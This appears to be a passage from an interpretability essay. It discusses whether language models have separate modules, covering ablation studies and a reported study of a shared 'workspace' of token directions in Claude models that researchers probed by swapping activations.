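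This matters for meta-level heuristics because a network might learn to check its work in the same piecemeal way. It could have separate checking habits for arithmetic, chess and legal questions, each closely tied to its knowledge of that subject. If an ablation then stopped the network from checking its sums, researchers would learn nothing about how it checks its work in general.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) found stronger evidence of separation. Each of their tasks combined two simpler ones, such as recognising pictures in which one shape is inside another and touches it. They searched for the weights behind one sub-task, removed them, and tested the network on both sub-tasks. The network often lost the targeted ability and kept the other, which is close to a double dissociation. As in most such studies, both sub-tasks were object-level, and the networks were small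 by current standards.

Searching for a set of weights that performs a sub-task can do some of the learning, because with enough weights to choose from, the search may find a combination that works even though the network never used it that way. Removing the weights from the full network is a better test of whether the network uses them. On recent language models, the closest equivalent is the loss-curvature edit, which separated specialised directions in the weights from shared ones but didn't sort them by level.

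### A workspace that many processes can read

If a network has separate parts, they need some way to affect one another. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a possible route in several Claude models. They took the idea of a global workspace from a theory of the human brain, in which many specialised processes work on their own and a few of their results at a time enter a shared workspace that all the others can read. The shared channel in Ruthenis's thought experiment serves much the same purpose.

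To look for a workspace, the researchers worked out a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. This was the direction that, on average over 1,000 texts, made the model more likely to write that token, either next or later. In the middle layers, typically about 25 of these directions are active at a time, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

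These directions can hold intermediate results that the model never writes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active. Swapping it for the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time.

Many operations can also read the same result. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. But this was a favourable example. In 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps put the expected answer first, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked worst for number words, which were only weakly active in the workspace to begin with.

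Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of the test that holds a signal constant. A concept such as "China" also leaves traces in the activations outside the workspace, and swapping only these traces changed the answer to a two-step question in 28% of trials. When the researchers kept the concept's workspace directions at their original values, the figure fell to 6%, so most of the swap's influence passed through the workspace. Separate parts that exchange signals would produce this result, but so could a single web that represents its intermediate results in a standard format.

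### How the task selects the knowledge

The task can also determine whether information a model is using enters its workspace. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Claude did this without any numbers appearing in the workspace, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked it how long a line was, the count appeared in the workspace, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

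This makes it possible to change one use of a belief without changing another. Given a passage in Spanish, the model could name its language, name an author who wrote in that language, or continue the text. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This result is hard to fit with the strongest form of the one-web view, on which changing any belief should affect everything that depends on it.

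Larger interventions produced similar results. The researchers removed the ten most active workspace directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams and on judging the mood of a text hardly changed. Accuracy on maths word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because it could read its intermediate results in the text it had written.

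Gurnee and colleagues distinguish flexible processing, which needs the workspace, from automatic processing, which does not. This differs from the distinction between object-level heuristics, which are about the world, and heuristics about how to reason. Working out how many legs a spider has is object-level but needs the workspace, and a well-practised habit of checking one's reasoning might not need it.

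The workspace can carry information about reasoning as well as about the world. While the model counted to five, the words "halfway" and "done" were active, and when it silently worked out 3² − 2, "arithmetic" and "math" appeared before "nine" and "seven". In another test, the model had to repeat or switch its last choice between A and B, depending on its reaction to the previous outcome. Swapping the workspace directions for "repeat" and "switch" reversed its choice. The choice between A and B is arguably object-level, and the words about counting might describe the task without controlling it. But if progress, strategies and facts all share one format, any process that reads the workspace could respond to all of them.

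### What the workspace leaves open

A route between parts isn't evidence that the parts exist, and Gurnee and colleagues state that they have no evidence of self-contained modules outside the workspace. The workspace isn't physically separate either. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that it consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, whereas their theory of the brain predicts dedicated cells with long connections. The workspace can be distinguished from the rest of the activations and partly adjusted on its own, but that doesn't mean it is stored separately.

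Some kind of shared format would also be useful in any network that works in several steps. If many later parts use the result of the part that computes "spider", it helps to put that result in the same place every time. Training could produce such a format whether or not the parts are otherwise independent.

The method also has trouble with the kind of content a meta-level heuristic might have. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they are related. The words "long", "calculation" and "check" could all be active because the model has a rule that long calculations need checking, or because it is processing a sentence about a long calculation that someone has already checked. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know what causes a concept to enter the workspace. This gap matters because a process that selects the knowledge a problem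 needs would be a good candidate for a meta-level mechanism.

Combining this method with the syllogisms could help show how belief affects logic. Researchers could give a model a valid argument with a false conclusion and measure how active the directions for "true", "false" and similar words are in its workspace. They could then hold those directions at the values they have in an argument of the same form made of invented words, such as "all blickets are daxes". If the model then accepted the argument, its beliefs would have been affecting the verdict through a signal that researchers can block. If it still rejected the argument, its beliefs would be affecting the logic by some other route, or the same weights would be handling both belief and logic.
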